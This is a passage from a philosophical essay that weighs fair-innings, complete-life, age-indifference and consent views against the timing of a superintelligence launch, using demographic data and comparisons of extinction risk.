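1 − 42/89 ≈ 53%

So on this view, the case for speed depends almost entirely on whether AI makes life better before seventy. Someone who holds this view should care less about whether AI would cure old age and more about whether it would make people's working lives happier.

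Taken literally, the view implies that the 80-year-old gains nothing from success, however long or wonderful the life it brings, and loses nothing if the launch kills him. His cutoff is undefined because both sides of the comparison are zero. He has no personal reason to hurry, because on this view his life no longer matters to him. The view also implies that a disease that painlessly killed everyone over seventy would do them no harm. I doubt that Callahan or Emanuel would accept this, and Bostrom's wording is milder: someone who lives much beyond seventy is "not thereby significantly better off".

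But a milder version gives very different results, because even a small value per year adds up over the 1,300 years that a successful launch offers.

| Value of a year after 70, compared with one before | Cutoff at 25 | Cutoff at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | nothing at stake |
| One hundredth | 27% | 99% |
| One tenth | 76% | 99% |
| The same | 96% | 99% |

If a year after seventy has any fixed value above zero, the 80-year-old's cutoff is 99 percent, because a smaller value reduces his possible gain and loss by the same proportion. If that value is one tenth of normal, which already seems somewhat disrespectful to people in their seventies, the 25-year-old should accept a 76 percent risk rather than never have AI.

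To keep the young cautious while still counting the years of the old, the value of a year has to keep falling with age. Suppose it halves every ten years after seventy, so that a year at 80 is worth half an ordinary year and a year at 90 a quarter. All the years after seventy, however many there are, are worth only about 14 ordinary years in total. The cutoffs are about 17 percent at 25 and a little under 60 percent at 80. This seems to me the most defensible form of the view, and it still gives the 80-year-old a real interest in an early launch.

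Considering only the choice between now and never exaggerates how much the view affects timing. If the 25-year-old man can wait while the risk falls from 20 percent by a tenth each year, the strict version of the view lengthens his best wait only from about 19 years to about 21. His death rate is so low that he has little reason to hurry even when the centuries he might gain count in full.

### Whether the view confuses age with frailty

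Bostrom thinks the full cup is appealing mainly because old age today usually comes with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, and few people would be eager for more years like that. But this only shows that seventy years are enough under present conditions. If superintelligence restored an 80-year-old's health, and her friends and family could expect to live longer too, it is hard to see why her next year should be worth less than a 30-year-old's.

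This is a strong reply to Emanuel, whose case rests largely on decline. If he could be as sharp and energetic at 90 as he was at 50, most of his reasons for refusing treatment at 75 would disappear. It is also a good reply to anyone who supports the complete-life view because of the decline they have seen in a nursing home.

Some versions of the view don't depend on frailty. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for 300 years. She is healthy but bored with everything, and she stops taking the elixir that keeps her alive. Williams thought that anyone with a fixed character would eventually run out of things that made life worth living. He may be right, though poor memory and good friends might delay this for a long time. But the argument supports a limit of several centuries rather than seventy years,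 so an 80-year-old could reasonably want to keep living to see whether it is true of him.

Bostrom's second reply is that old people want to go on living, even in poor health. He cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, who interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centers for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998). They asked each patient to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. A patient who thought nine months in excellent health was as good as the full year was, in effect, willing to give up three months.

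On average, the patients equated a year in their current health with 9.7 months in excellent health. Just over two-thirds would give up at most one month, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. Six percent would have accepted two weeks or less in excellent health instead of a year in their current health. The researchers also asked the people who made medical decisions for the patients, mostly spouses and adult children, to guess the patients' answers. These decision-makers tended to overestimate how much time the patients would give up, and a fifth of them were off by at least three months. Patients who were still alive a year later were slightly less willing to trade time for health than they had been at first.

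The study is decent evidence against the strict version of the complete-life view, because these patients would have had no reason to hold on to every month if years after eighty were worthless to them. It also suggests that younger people are bad at imagining what life is worth to the old, so anyone who decides at 57 that 75 years are enough has reason to doubt that judgment.

The sample leaves out many of the people who might least want to live longer. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports that the researchers excluded patients in hospice or psychiatric care, those who had come from other institutions, and those who didn't speak English. Patients also had to be well enough to answer the questions, which ruled out anyone with severe dementia. The interviews took place in 1993 and 1994, on the fourth day of a hospital stay, when people may be unusually afraid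 of dying. Only survivors could answer again a year later, so their answers may not show how the whole group's views would have changed.

Other old people are more willing to trade time for health. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used a 2002 national survey of older Americans, whose respondents equated ten years in imperfect health with 6.9 years in perfect health. They would therefore give up about 31 percent of their time, compared with 19 percent among the hospital patients. The two studies asked different questions, and giving up three of your next ten years is less frightening than giving up three of your next twelve months. But the comparison suggests the hospital study may overstate how much old people in general prefer time to health.

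Neither survey covered centuries of extra life, or risking other people's lives to get it. A woman of 84 who won't give up a month might still be content to die at 95. Her answer also doesn't show how a year of her life should compare with a year of a 25-year-old's, because the trade involves only her own life.

The hospital study raises one difficulty for the case for speed. If a year in the patients' current health is worth 9.7 months in excellent health, curing everything wrong with them would improve the year by less than a quarter. Tsevat's explanation was that people adapt to illness and disability they would once have thought unbearable. Some calculations in favor of an early launch assume that life afterward would be twice as good, and most of that improvement would have to come from something other than better health.

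### Whether a fair innings should rise if people lived to 500

Suppose a launch has succeeded and everyone expects to live to 500. A woman of 90, with the body of a 25-year-old, dies in a climbing accident. Her friends would probably feel that she had died very young, and hearing that she had outlived nearly everyone in history would not console them.

The fair innings view can explain the friends' reaction more easily than the complete-life view can. The fair innings would have risen with the normal lifespan, whereas on the complete-life view she had already had about all the life that was worth having. People who share the friends' reaction therefore have a reason to prefer the fair innings view.

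A rising innings would matter most if the new medicine spread slowly. If people in rich countries could expect 500 years while people in poor countries still died at seventy, it would seem wrong to tell a 75-year-old in a poor country that he had already had his share. Persad and colleagues let each society decide what counts as a complete life, which is reasonable when lifespans differ by ten or twenty years but would be much harder to defend if they differed by four centuries.

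The fair innings stays at around seventy years until a launch or some other breakthrough lengthens people's lives. But even setting Harris's threshold at 500 years today wouldn't justify an immediate launch. The 25-year-old and the 80-year-old would both be below it, so their lives would count equally. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would drop from about 16 years to about ten.

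## The view that no age group may impose the risk on another

All the views so far set the launch date by comparing what people of different ages stand to gain or lose, and giving priority to those with the stronger claims. Some people would reject this approach. They think an 80-year-old's life matters as much as a 25-year-old's, and that neither person may gamble with the other's life.

Two arguments lead to this position. Harris argued that age never weakens anyone's claim to go on living, and Häggström argues that nobody should expose the whole world to a risk of extinction without its consent. In practice both count against trading one age group's lives for another's, but they do so for different reasons and have different gaps.

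### Harris's case against counting age

Harris thought that killing wrongs people of 17 and 70 equally if both want to go on living, because each loses the rest of their life, and hardly anyone knows how long that will be. In his view, if rescuers pass over an accident victim because he has cancer and only six months to live, he suffers a double injustice, because they treat his first misfortune as a reason for the second. He also thought that if a fire broke out in a lecture theatre full of students in their mid-twenties, it would be wrong for rescuers to shout "youngest first!", and that this would still be wrong if the students' ages ranged from 17 to 55.

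Harris saw a difficulty with this. One drug would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month each, and another, at the same cost, would give 1,000 patients ten years each. Most people would choose the second drug, so they must think that length of life matters. He answered that adding up time also has odd results. If the first drug helped 121,000 people, it would produce more months than the second, and anyone adding up time would have to choose it instead. This is a good reply to people who only add up years, but it doesn't show that length never matters.

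In 1985 Harris accepted a fair innings as a last resort. Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, reports that Harris later rejected it completely in favor of strict age indifference, the subject of Harris's article *The age-indifference principle and equality* (2005). Harris and Regmi (2012), in *Ageism and equality*, disputed the claim that NICE's decisions are not ageist.

The idea gained more support during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Human rights and COVID-19 triage* agrees with critics who consider age cut-offs for intensive care unlawful discrimination. The American Geriatrics Society took a similar position under US law, according to *Age in the Time of COVID-19*. But opposing cut-offs is a weaker position than Harris's, because it still lets doctors consider each patient's chance of survival, which tends to fall with age.

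Applied to AI, strict age indifference means that a failed launch wrongs an 80-year-old as much as a 25-year-old, so nobody can dismiss the older person's death on the grounds that they had few years left. It also excludes the largest figure in the case for speed, the number of years gained, because a treatment that gives someone 1,400 years counts as saving one life, just as a pacemaker might.

Holm points out that counting lives saved is harder than it seems, because the same person can be saved many times. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people ventilated patients by hand in shifts, and each new shift arguably saved the same patient again. A superintelligence that kept a woman alive for 1,400 years might save her life hundreds of times. If every rescue counts, the length of her life matters even when we count only lives saved.

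Harris thought that when we can't save everybody, we should save as many people as possible, and Holm extends this to cases where we know only the probabilities. If the extinction risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this rule favors waiting about ten years and then launching, whether or not everyone agrees. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), Harris imagines a society that picks healthy people at random and kills them so that their organs can save two or more others, and he argues that this is much harder to object to than it seems. An objection to the gamble therefore needs some basis other than the equal value of lives, since someone can believe that every life counts the same and still be willing to gamble with all of them.

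### Why sharing medicine differs from imposing a risk

Davies distinguishes "microageism", preferring the younger of two patients when doctors can extend only one life, from "macroageism", giving younger people priority in public health spending. Launching superintelligence early fits neither description, because it endangers people who were not ill. Harris also allowed age to matter only when the choice was forced, as in a hospital without enough beds to save everyone, whereas nobody has to launch superintelligence this year.

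Bostrom's heart patient may reasonably accept a 20 percent risk of dying in surgery. Suppose the operation works only if everyone in his city has it on the same day. His reasons for wanting it are as good as before, and some of his neighbors may want it too. But he can't consent for the rest of them, even if the operation would add years to the average life in the city.

One way around this is to ask what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* uses this test against Harris. Someone who didn't know whether they were 20 or 60 would want a hospital to save the 20-year-old over the 60-year-old, because that would add about 60 years of life instead of about 20.

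The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes two versions of the test. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, people have an equal chance of being anybody, so they choose whatever is best on average. For AI, this gives the same answer as adding up everyone's interests. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, they don't know the odds, so they make the worst position as good as possible. This hardly helps here, since some children will die young whatever the launch date. The entry expresses doubt that either version is much use for real risks. Hypothetical agreement is also a poor substitute for consent. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not justify it by saying that the patient would have agreed if he hadn't known who he was.

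Many philosophers accept that we have a right not to have others expose us to a risk of harm, as Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. But nearly everything we do puts someone at risk. A woman who drives to work slightly raises the chance of death for everyone in town, so an absolute right would forbid her to drive.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first counts only risks above some threshold as violations of the right, and the second allows people to impose risks as long as they compensate those affected. The paper finds serious practical problems with both. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already noticed one problem with a threshold. If stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, it is hard to see why a small probability of serious harm should not.

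These problems matter less for AI than for driving. A 5 or 20 percent chance of killing everyone is clearly above the threshold, even if we don't know exactly where the threshold lies. Compensation can't help people once they are dead, and few healthy 25-year-olds would accept a one-in-five chance of dying next week in exchange for any sum they could spend before then.

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the everyday examples defeat the objection altogether. We might run someone over on the way to work or give a friend the flu, so Decker argues that risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has accepted that only consequences matter. The first point is right, but the second doesn't follow. I can accept my neighbor driving past my house at 30 miles an hour and object to 130, without agreeing that 130 would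 be fine if he benefited enough from it.

### What consent would require

Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) begins with a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks you and two members of your family whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be putting at risk. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about AI companies that say they want to defend democracy.

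Häggström admits that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. To make the example fairer, suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. If waiting would raise the passenger's chance of dying by more than about four percentage points, the jump would save lives on average, and most families would probably agree to it, though the driver should still ask. If the chance of a crash were 20 percent, the driver should let out anyone who refused. With a launch of superintelligence, people who refuse the risk can't be let out.

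Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that anything less than a veto for each person shouldn't be called informed consent, because some people can't opt out. Häggström doesn't require such a veto, because it would prohibit almost any large project. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

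Nobody knows how such a vote would go. Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to find even a 1 percent risk crazy. He cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence, but someone can want that and still accept a low enough risk.

If people voted purely out of self-interest, most would vote to wait. Even a 40-year-old American man would do best to wait about 13 years if the risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year. A majority vote would therefore protect the young from an early launch, but it would not protect the people who were outvoted. An 80-year-old who voted for an early launch and lost would not have consented to the delay.

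One vote also shouldn't count as consent to every later system. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2 percent each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not.

### Deaths during a delay, vetoes and children

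People who die waiting for a launch have not consented to the delay either. If the launch would have saved them, a government that forbids it has chosen a policy under which they die. Harris couldn't dismiss this objection, because he thought it was wrong to fail to save someone who wants to live, as well as to kill them.

One defence of delay is that nobody has a claim to a rescue that puts others in serious danger. The usual defence, that a failed launch kills people while a delay only lets them die of something else, is weaker because a ban also stops others from rescuing those who are dying. Suppose a factory could make a drug that dying patients need, but with a one-in-five chance of releasing a gas that kills the whole town. A council that closed the factory would not wrong the patients, though it would owe them a serious search for a safer method. If the chance of a leak were one in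 ten billion, closing the factory would be indefensible.

So the answer works only if the extinction risk is substantial. Someone who agrees with Barnett that the risk is already very low can reject it. A government that makes old people wait for safety should at least make sure the safety work gets done, and probably spend more on ordinary medicine in the meantime.

Under a unanimity rule, any one person could veto a launch, so there would never be one. If any one person could also veto a delay, no policy would be allowed. Giving people a veto only over launching would settle the dispute in favor of delay from the start.

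According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson's own solution is to treat the right against risk as one that we can sometimes override. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both benefit. More generally, he considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

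Whether a launch works to a 25-year-old's advantage depends on the alternative. If success brought 1,400 years of life, a launch today at a 20 percent risk would be a good bet for him compared with never having superintelligence, but a bad one compared with waiting ten years for a 5 percent risk. Hansson's principle could therefore permit a launch eventually without permitting an early one for the sake of the old. This is the best reply to the problem of vetoes, because it protects each person's interests without letting anyone block everything.

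Children can't consent to either policy, so others must decide for them. Parents can agree to dangerous surgery that their sick child needs, but not to dangerous surgery on a healthy child for her grandfather's benefit. The Kathmandu Post's *Is age discrimination acceptable* (2020) uses a similar test for medicine. Parents vote on which of two drugs to produce, and since one would raise their child's risk of dying before 40, they should vote for the other. If parents voted on AI this way, most would want a long delay, because waiting roughly 25 years is best for a 5-year-old boy. The parents of a child with an incurable cancer would vote for an immediate launch, and they would be right to if they had to consider only their own child's interests.

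### Whether a risk to everyone is like the death of some

A reader of the paper's forum version objected that Bostrom's simplest model would also approve of killing 97 percent of people for the sake of the other 3 percent. The reader argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than this massacre, because the survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would usually leave nobody alive. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the massacre, which is itself horrible. It would still be horrible if the survivors were chosen at random to make it fairer, or if whole families and their friends were chosen together to avoid separating them.

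Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad. A lottery would also give people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians would object to.

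His first point is fair, but the reader noted that large risks are acceptable under the more elaborate models too. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's rule is to launch when it reaches 32 percent, and the matching massacre would kill almost a third of the world. The point about equality is weaker, since few people would prefer a disaster that kills everyone to one that spares some.

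The distinction between killing people and allowing progress to continue is more plausible, but it also weakens the case for speed. If killing is worse than letting events take their course, then deaths in a failed launch are worse than the same number of deaths from aging during a delay. Bostrom could say that launching only lets progress continue, which might be true of a government that chooses not to intervene but is hardly true of the company that switches the system on.

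Jones's model also treats a chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of the same share of people, because each person's own risk of dying is the same in both cases. He says the acceptable risk could be lower if the model allowed for the common feeling that the two are different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example. Some people would rather accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, even though the first causes twice as many deaths on average. If it is reasonable to be especially careful about large disasters, it is most reasonable when the disaster is extinction.

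But the same entry describes another common intuition that favors the old. Many people would rather expose a hundred people to a 1 percent chance of death each than expose one person to a 90 percent chance, even though the first option causes slightly more deaths on average. A ten-year delay gives an 80-year-old man a 62 percent chance of dying before the launch, while a launch today spreads its risk evenly over everyone. Someone who dislikes concentrating danger on a few people therefore has some reason to prefer an earlier launch.

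### Grandparents and grandchildren

Bostrom guesses that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out. He finds the effect of friendship unclear, since the very old have often lost many friends and the very young have not made many yet.

Equal love doesn't guarantee that the effects cancel, because the two sides may have different amounts at stake. For example, a man of 80 and his grandson of 25 might face a choice between a launch today at a 20 percent risk and one in ten years at 5 percent. Waiting lowers the grandfather's chance of living through a successful launch from 80 to 36 percent and raises the grandson's from 80 to 93 percent. If these chances are all they care about, the grandfather would prefer to wait only if he cared more than three times as much about his grandson's survival as about his own. The grandson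 would prefer to launch today if he cared even a third as much about his grandfather's survival as about his own.

The result changes if AI medicine would add only 20 years to each life. If AI were launched today, the grandfather would gain about seven years on average and the grandson would lose about eleven. The grandfather would want to wait if he cared about his grandson's years at least two-thirds as much as his own, which most grandparents probably do. The grandson would want to hurry only if he cared about his grandfather's years more than one and a half times as much as his own. So caring about each other makes the young more willing to hurry if the medical gains are enormous, but makes the old more willing to wait if the gains are modest.

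People can also accept the risk out of love for a relative, in which case it is not imposed on them. A 25-year-old who wants an early launch for his grandfather's sake has consented to the danger, but only for himself. Other 25-year-olds whose grandparents are already dead don't have that reason to accept it.

### People not yet born

People who don't exist can't consent to anything, and the person-affecting view doesn't count their interests. Häggström objects that the view also leaves out part of what living people want, since he and many others care about future generations.

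Several readers of Bostrom's paper made the same objection. He answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, and that they spend much less on climate change and nuclear waste than on amenities for the living. One critic accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this was very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life.

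Decker argues that people who would be born in a world without superintelligence would refuse the gamble if we could ask them, but that even a slight change in when their parents conceived would lead to different people being born. Since there is no definite group of future people to bargain with, Decker would rather respect the preferences of the living. The same problem makes it hard to say whom extinction would wrong, apart from the people it killed, but the living can still want others to come after them.

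If we count future people directly, their numbers can outweigh every other consideration. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, but 10 billion if we include the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in the future, by a conservative estimate of Bostrom's. He is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and thinks such arguments are unnecessary when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.

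A little concern for future generations can justify a much later launch. One reader of Bostrom's paper calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In one of Bostrom's cases, the extinction risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and the average person should wait eight months before launch. The sacrifice would allow a wait of nearly 11 years, which would cut the extinction risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

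## Who would die early under delay and who under extinction

Nearly half of the people who die in an ordinary year are under seventy, compared with about 93 percent of the people extinction would kill. This gap is the main reason the fair innings view favors caution. But about 30 million people under seventy still die each year, so someone who holds this view can't treat delay as harmless to the young.

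### Deaths in an ordinary year

*All countries*, a table of United Nations projections from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world population of 8.3 billion in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, which makes 64 million deaths a year. Using the same UN data, Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025) report in *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* that nearly half of deaths in 2019 came at 70 or older, and project that the share will approach 70 percent by 2050. If the share rises steadily, about 46 percent of deaths in 2026 will come before 70.

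People alive today are, on average, much younger than those who die each year. According to *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, 6.4 percent of the world's people were over 70 in 2022, and 12.2 percent will be by 2050. That suggests about 7 percent are over 70 now, which leaves about 7.7 billion people under 70.

According to *Halving premature death and improving quality of life at all ages* (Norheim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a child who faced the death rates of 2019 throughout life would have a 31 percent chance of dying before seventy. The share of actual deaths that come before seventy is higher than that, because the world has many more people under seventy than over it.

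Both figures hide enormous differences between countries. The chance of dying before seventy is 12 percent in Japan, 22 percent in the United States and 63 percent in Nigeria. In Australia, half of the people who died in 2024 were at least 82, according to AIHW's *Age at death*. In sub-Saharan Africa, the average age at death in 2023 was 38 for women and under 36 for men, as *Global mortality patterns shift as COVID-19 recedes* reports. (These averages are low partly because the region has so many children, and not only because its death rates are high.)

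### How much a year's delay must reduce the risk

Suppose a successful launch would prevent all ordinary deaths from the day it happened. During a year's delay, 64 million people would die, and each percentage point the delay took off the extinction risk would save 83 million lives in expectation. If every death counts equally, the delay saves as many lives as it loses when it cuts the risk by 0.77 percentage points. The exact figure is lower, because some of the people who die waiting would otherwise have died in a failed launch. At a 20 percent extinction risk, it is about 0.62 percentage points.

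If only deaths before seventy count, a year's delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to break even, because the delay means 30 million such deaths and extinction would mean 7.7 billion. But this treats a death at 69 like a death at 2. Shortfall years, the years by which a death falls short of seventy, fit the idea of a fair innings better, because they count a death at 2 as 68 years and a death at 69 as one.

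The table gives estimates of the shortfall years in a year of ordinary deaths. Most of the death counts come from *Global, regional, and national under-5 mortality, adult mortality, age-specific mortality*, which covers 2016. The counts for ages 5 to 24 and the split at age seventy are estimates, based partly on the share of deaths after 75 in *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017*. The average shortfalls are also estimates.

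| Age at death | Deaths in a year | Average shortfall | Total shortfall years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 5.0 million | 69 years | 350 million |
| 5 to 24 | 1.5 million | 55 years | 80 million |
| 25 to 49 | 6.9 million | 31 years | 210 million |
| 50 to 69 | 14.4 million | 8.5 years | 120 million |
| 70 and over | 26.9 million | none | none |
| All ages | 54.7 million | 14 years | 760 million |

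Extinction would cause about 300 billion shortfall years. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* gives a figure of 3.3 billion people under 25, who would account for nearly two-thirds of that total. The average person alive would fall 36 years short of a fair innings, compared with 14 for the average person who dies in an ordinary year.

Dividing 760 million by 300 billion gives a break-even cut of about 0.25 percentage points, a third of the figure when every death counts equally. About nine million more people die each year now than in 2016, but the increase is mostly among older people. Even if deaths had risen by the same proportion at every age, the break-even cut would be only 0.3 points.

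Seventy is a somewhat arbitrary threshold, so it is worth trying others.

| Length of a fair innings | Break-even cut, counting deaths before that age | Break-even cut, counting shortfall years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 points | 0.24 points |
| 70 | 0.4 points | 0.25 points |
| 80 | 0.5 points | 0.29 points |
| No threshold | 0.77 points | – |

The choice of threshold matters a fair amount if we count deaths but hardly at all if we count shortfall years. Raising it from 60 to 80 adds many deaths, but most of them fall only a few years short. Children under five, who die far below all three thresholds, account for more than a third of the shortfall years whichever one we use.

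Delay is easier to justify on the fair innings view, but it must still reduce the risk of extinction by enough. Whether the choice of view affects the decision depends on the size of that reduction. If a year's delay cuts a 20 percent risk by a tenth, the risk falls by two percentage points, which is enough to justify waiting on every count in the table. Cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth removes only 0.2 points, which is too little on every count. The views disagree between these cases. At a 5 percent risk, the same proportional cut removes half a point, so someone who counts shortfall years should wait, while someone who counts every death equally should launch.

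The disagreement will probably grow as the world ages. Chang and colleagues expect 9.5 deaths per 1,000 people in 2050, which would raise the break-even cut to 0.95 percentage points if every death counts. If only deaths before seventy count, it would fall to about a third of a percentage point, because a much larger share of the people dying will be old.

### The value of the year spent waiting

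Dividing one total by the other leaves out a benefit of delay. Everyone under seventy who lives through the year gets one more year of their innings, so they would fall short of seventy by one year less if the launch then failed. That year matters a lot if only the years before seventy count, but hardly at all to someone who hopes for 1,400 years.

At a 5 percent risk, the extra year prevents about 390 million shortfall years in expectation, because 7.7 billion people each have a 5 percent chance of needing it. That offsets half of the shortfall from ordinary deaths and lowers the break-even cut in risk from 0.25 points to about 0.12. Above a risk of about 9 percent, the extra year prevents more shortfall than ordinary deaths cause, so waiting would be better even if safety research achieved nothing that year.

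This surprisingly strong conclusion depends on giving no weight to life after seventy. Anyone who thinks a 75-year-old's death is a loss, but a smaller one than a child's, should put the break-even cut between this figure and 0.77 points. At low risks, even the strict version requires some safety progress, because so many of the people who die waiting are children.

### Why the answer reverses between Europe and Africa

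Counting every death equally makes delay look worse for Europeans than for Africans. INED lists 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people in Europe and 7.5 in Africa, so the break-even cuts in extinction risk for a one-year delay are 1.14 and 0.75 percentage points. Europe has the higher death rate, despite a life expectancy 15 years longer, because its population is much older.

Counting shortfall years reverses this. If people in Africa die at 37 on average, the average death there falls at least 33 years short of seventy. The average living African is probably in their mid-twenties, about 46 years short. The break-even cut for Africa is then a little over half a percentage point. In Europe, if a quarter of deaths come before seventy and fall 11 years short on average, the break-even cut is about 0.1 percentage points. Both are rough estimates, since the average age at death used for Africa covers only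 sub-Saharan Africa, but the gap is too large to be explained by flaws in the data.

The fair innings argument for delay is much stronger in rich countries. A healthy 25-year-old in Tokyo will almost certainly reach seventy if nothing goes badly wrong. At today's death rates, a newborn in Lagos probably won't, but a successful AI launch might change that.

But much of what kills young people in poor countries doesn't require a superintelligence to fix. Chang and colleagues attribute 16 percent of all deaths in 2019 to a group of infections and conditions around birth that includes malaria, measles, diarrhea and tuberculosis. Doctors already know how to prevent or treat most of these. Norheim and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2019, 34 countries, both rich and poor, halved the chance of dying before seventy in 31 years or less. A government that delayed AI for the sake of the young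 could pay for more vaccines and clinics, which could do a lot for the young people who would otherwise die during the delay.

### If the medicine arrives late or misses people

The break-even cuts above hold if a successful launch prevents every ordinary death at once. If it prevented only half of those deaths at each age, each cut would halve, to roughly 0.38 points for all deaths and 0.13 for shortfall years.

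Who gets the medicine matters more than how many people get it. If it reached only Europe and North America in its first years, where about 12 million people die each year, the break-even cut in extinction risk would be about 0.14 percentage points counting every death. Counting shortfall years instead, it would be below 0.02 points, because most of those deaths come after seventy. On the fair innings view, the case for speed therefore depends almost entirely on getting the benefits to poor countries quickly, which has been difficult even with drugs that cost a few dollars.

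If the treatments always come ten years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year means they come too late for people who would die in the eleventh year from now, rather than for those who would die this year. People now alive will be older by then and will die at a higher rate, so the break-even cut rises from 0.77 to about 0.9 points if every death counts.

For shortfall years, the cut falls from 0.25 to about 0.15 points. Nobody now alive will be under ten when the treatments arrive, so a delay can't cause any of them to die in early childhood. Children born later would still be at risk, but they don't count on a strictly person-affecting view.

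The same problem arises on a smaller scale without any lag. By INED's birth and infant death rates, about 3.4 million babies die each year before their first birthday. Most of the babies who will die during the coming year haven't been born yet. Leaving them out lowers the break-even cut for shortfall years to just under 0.2 points. Few people would defend excluding them, which suggests that a government using the fair innings view should count children born during the delay. But then it should also count the ones who would die in a failed launch.

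### Whether today's young will outlive today's old

Bostrom's "total life years" measure gives more weight to people whose whole lives would be shorter without superintelligence. He thinks future medical progress would make a graph of total lifespan against present age in wealthy countries U-shaped, with its lowest point at around 80. The very oldest have already had long lives, but they are few, so the measure would favor an earlier launch.

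Testing this requires two kinds of life expectancy. Period life expectancy is how long someone would live, on average, if the death rates of a single year never changed. Cohort life expectancy uses the death rates that people born in a particular year actually face as they age, so for people still alive it has to include a forecast. Ordinary life tables are period tables, so they leave out the progress that Bostrom's argument depends on.

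The table below adds that progress for American men. It uses approximate current death rates and assumes they fall by the same percentage every year at every age.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Man of 25 dies at | Man of 50 dies at | Man of 65 dies at | Man of 80 dies at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (period table) | 77 | 80 | 83 | 88 or 89 |
| 1% | 82 | 82 | 84 | 89 |
| 2% | 89 or 90 | 85 | 85 | 89 |

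With no progress, the older men have longer total lives. At 1 percent a year, the 80-year-old is still well ahead. The youngest man catches up with him only at about 2 percent. A U-shape then appears, but its lowest point is between 50 and 65 instead of near 80. The extra weight would therefore go to middle-aged people, who have less reason to hurry than the very old.

A fall in death rates of 2 percent a year for six decades would be fast. Worldwide, death rates after seventy fell by 0.8 percent a year in both the 2000s and the 2010s, according to Chang and colleagues. In the United States, death rates between ages 15 and 69 rose in the 2010s. Norheim and colleagues report that the chance of dying before seventy, a rough guide to progress among younger adults, fell by 3.9 percent a year in South Korea, 1.9 percent in Japan and 1.2 percent in western Europe and Canada. Bostrom's claim looks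 plausible for South Korea but doubtful for American men.

### What cohort forecasts add

Women in the longest-lived countries are a better case for him. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses six methods to forecast lifespans for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Among women born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For women born later, the forecast rise is only 0.22 to 0.29 years.

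If the old trend continued, a woman born in 2000 would live to about 109, but the forecasts imply roughly 93 to 98. A woman who is 80 now in one of these countries can expect to reach about 91 or 92. The younger woman would still live longer, as Bostrom predicts, but by one to seven years instead of the seventeen implied by the old trend.

The old trend is a poor guide because so much of it came from saving children. In Switzerland, shrinking gains before the age of five account for more than half of the slowdown, while gains after 60 have hardly slowed. Child mortality in rich countries is now so low that it can't fall much further, and lowering it wouldn't lengthen the life of someone who is already 25.

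The forecasts could be too pessimistic. When Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on women born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans were already known, several methods underestimated those lifespans. Errors of that size would explain 13 to 79 percent of the gap between the old trend and the new forecasts, depending on the method. But when they assumed that death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the Swiss gain rose only to 0.32 years per year of birth, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

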